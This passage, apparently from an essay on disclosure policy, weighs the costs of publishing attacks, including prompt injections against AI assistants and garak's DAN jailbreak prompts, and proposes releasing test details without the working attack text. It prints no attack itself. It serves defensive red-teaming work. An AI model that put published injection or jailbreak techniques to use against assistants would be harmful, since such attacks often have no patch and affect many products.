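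However, publishing attacks saves work for the least capable attackers. In Google DeepMind's experiment, stored strategies helped a weaker model far more than a stronger one. Prompt injection also has no reliable equivalent of a software patch, so a published attack may keep working against many products that use the same model. Even proper use carries a risk. CISA's *Atomic Red Team*, the agency's listing for the tool, warns that using it could make malicious activity harder for some organisations to identify. Analysts who see test alerts every week may well dismiss a real one.

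The case for publishing an attack is strongest when a fix exists or the attack is already widely known, as with garak's DAN prompts, and weakest for a new injection that works against many assistants. Publication can also make a test's results unreliable if developers train on it.

People who publish attacks already use several compromises. Skylight released its list of strings only after Cylance had sent out a patch. Hugging Face published commands from its July intrusion but removed credentials and machine names. Atomic Red Team requires the source code of any custom program so that users can inspect it before running it. Many researchers publish their results but withhold the attack itself.

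If an attack has no fix, a library could publish everything except the working attack text. The preconditions, expected telemetry, candidate rules and benign twin are most useful to defenders and help an intruder comparatively little. Each company would then have to write its own attack text or get it from someone it trusts, so two companies could no longer be sure they had run the same test.
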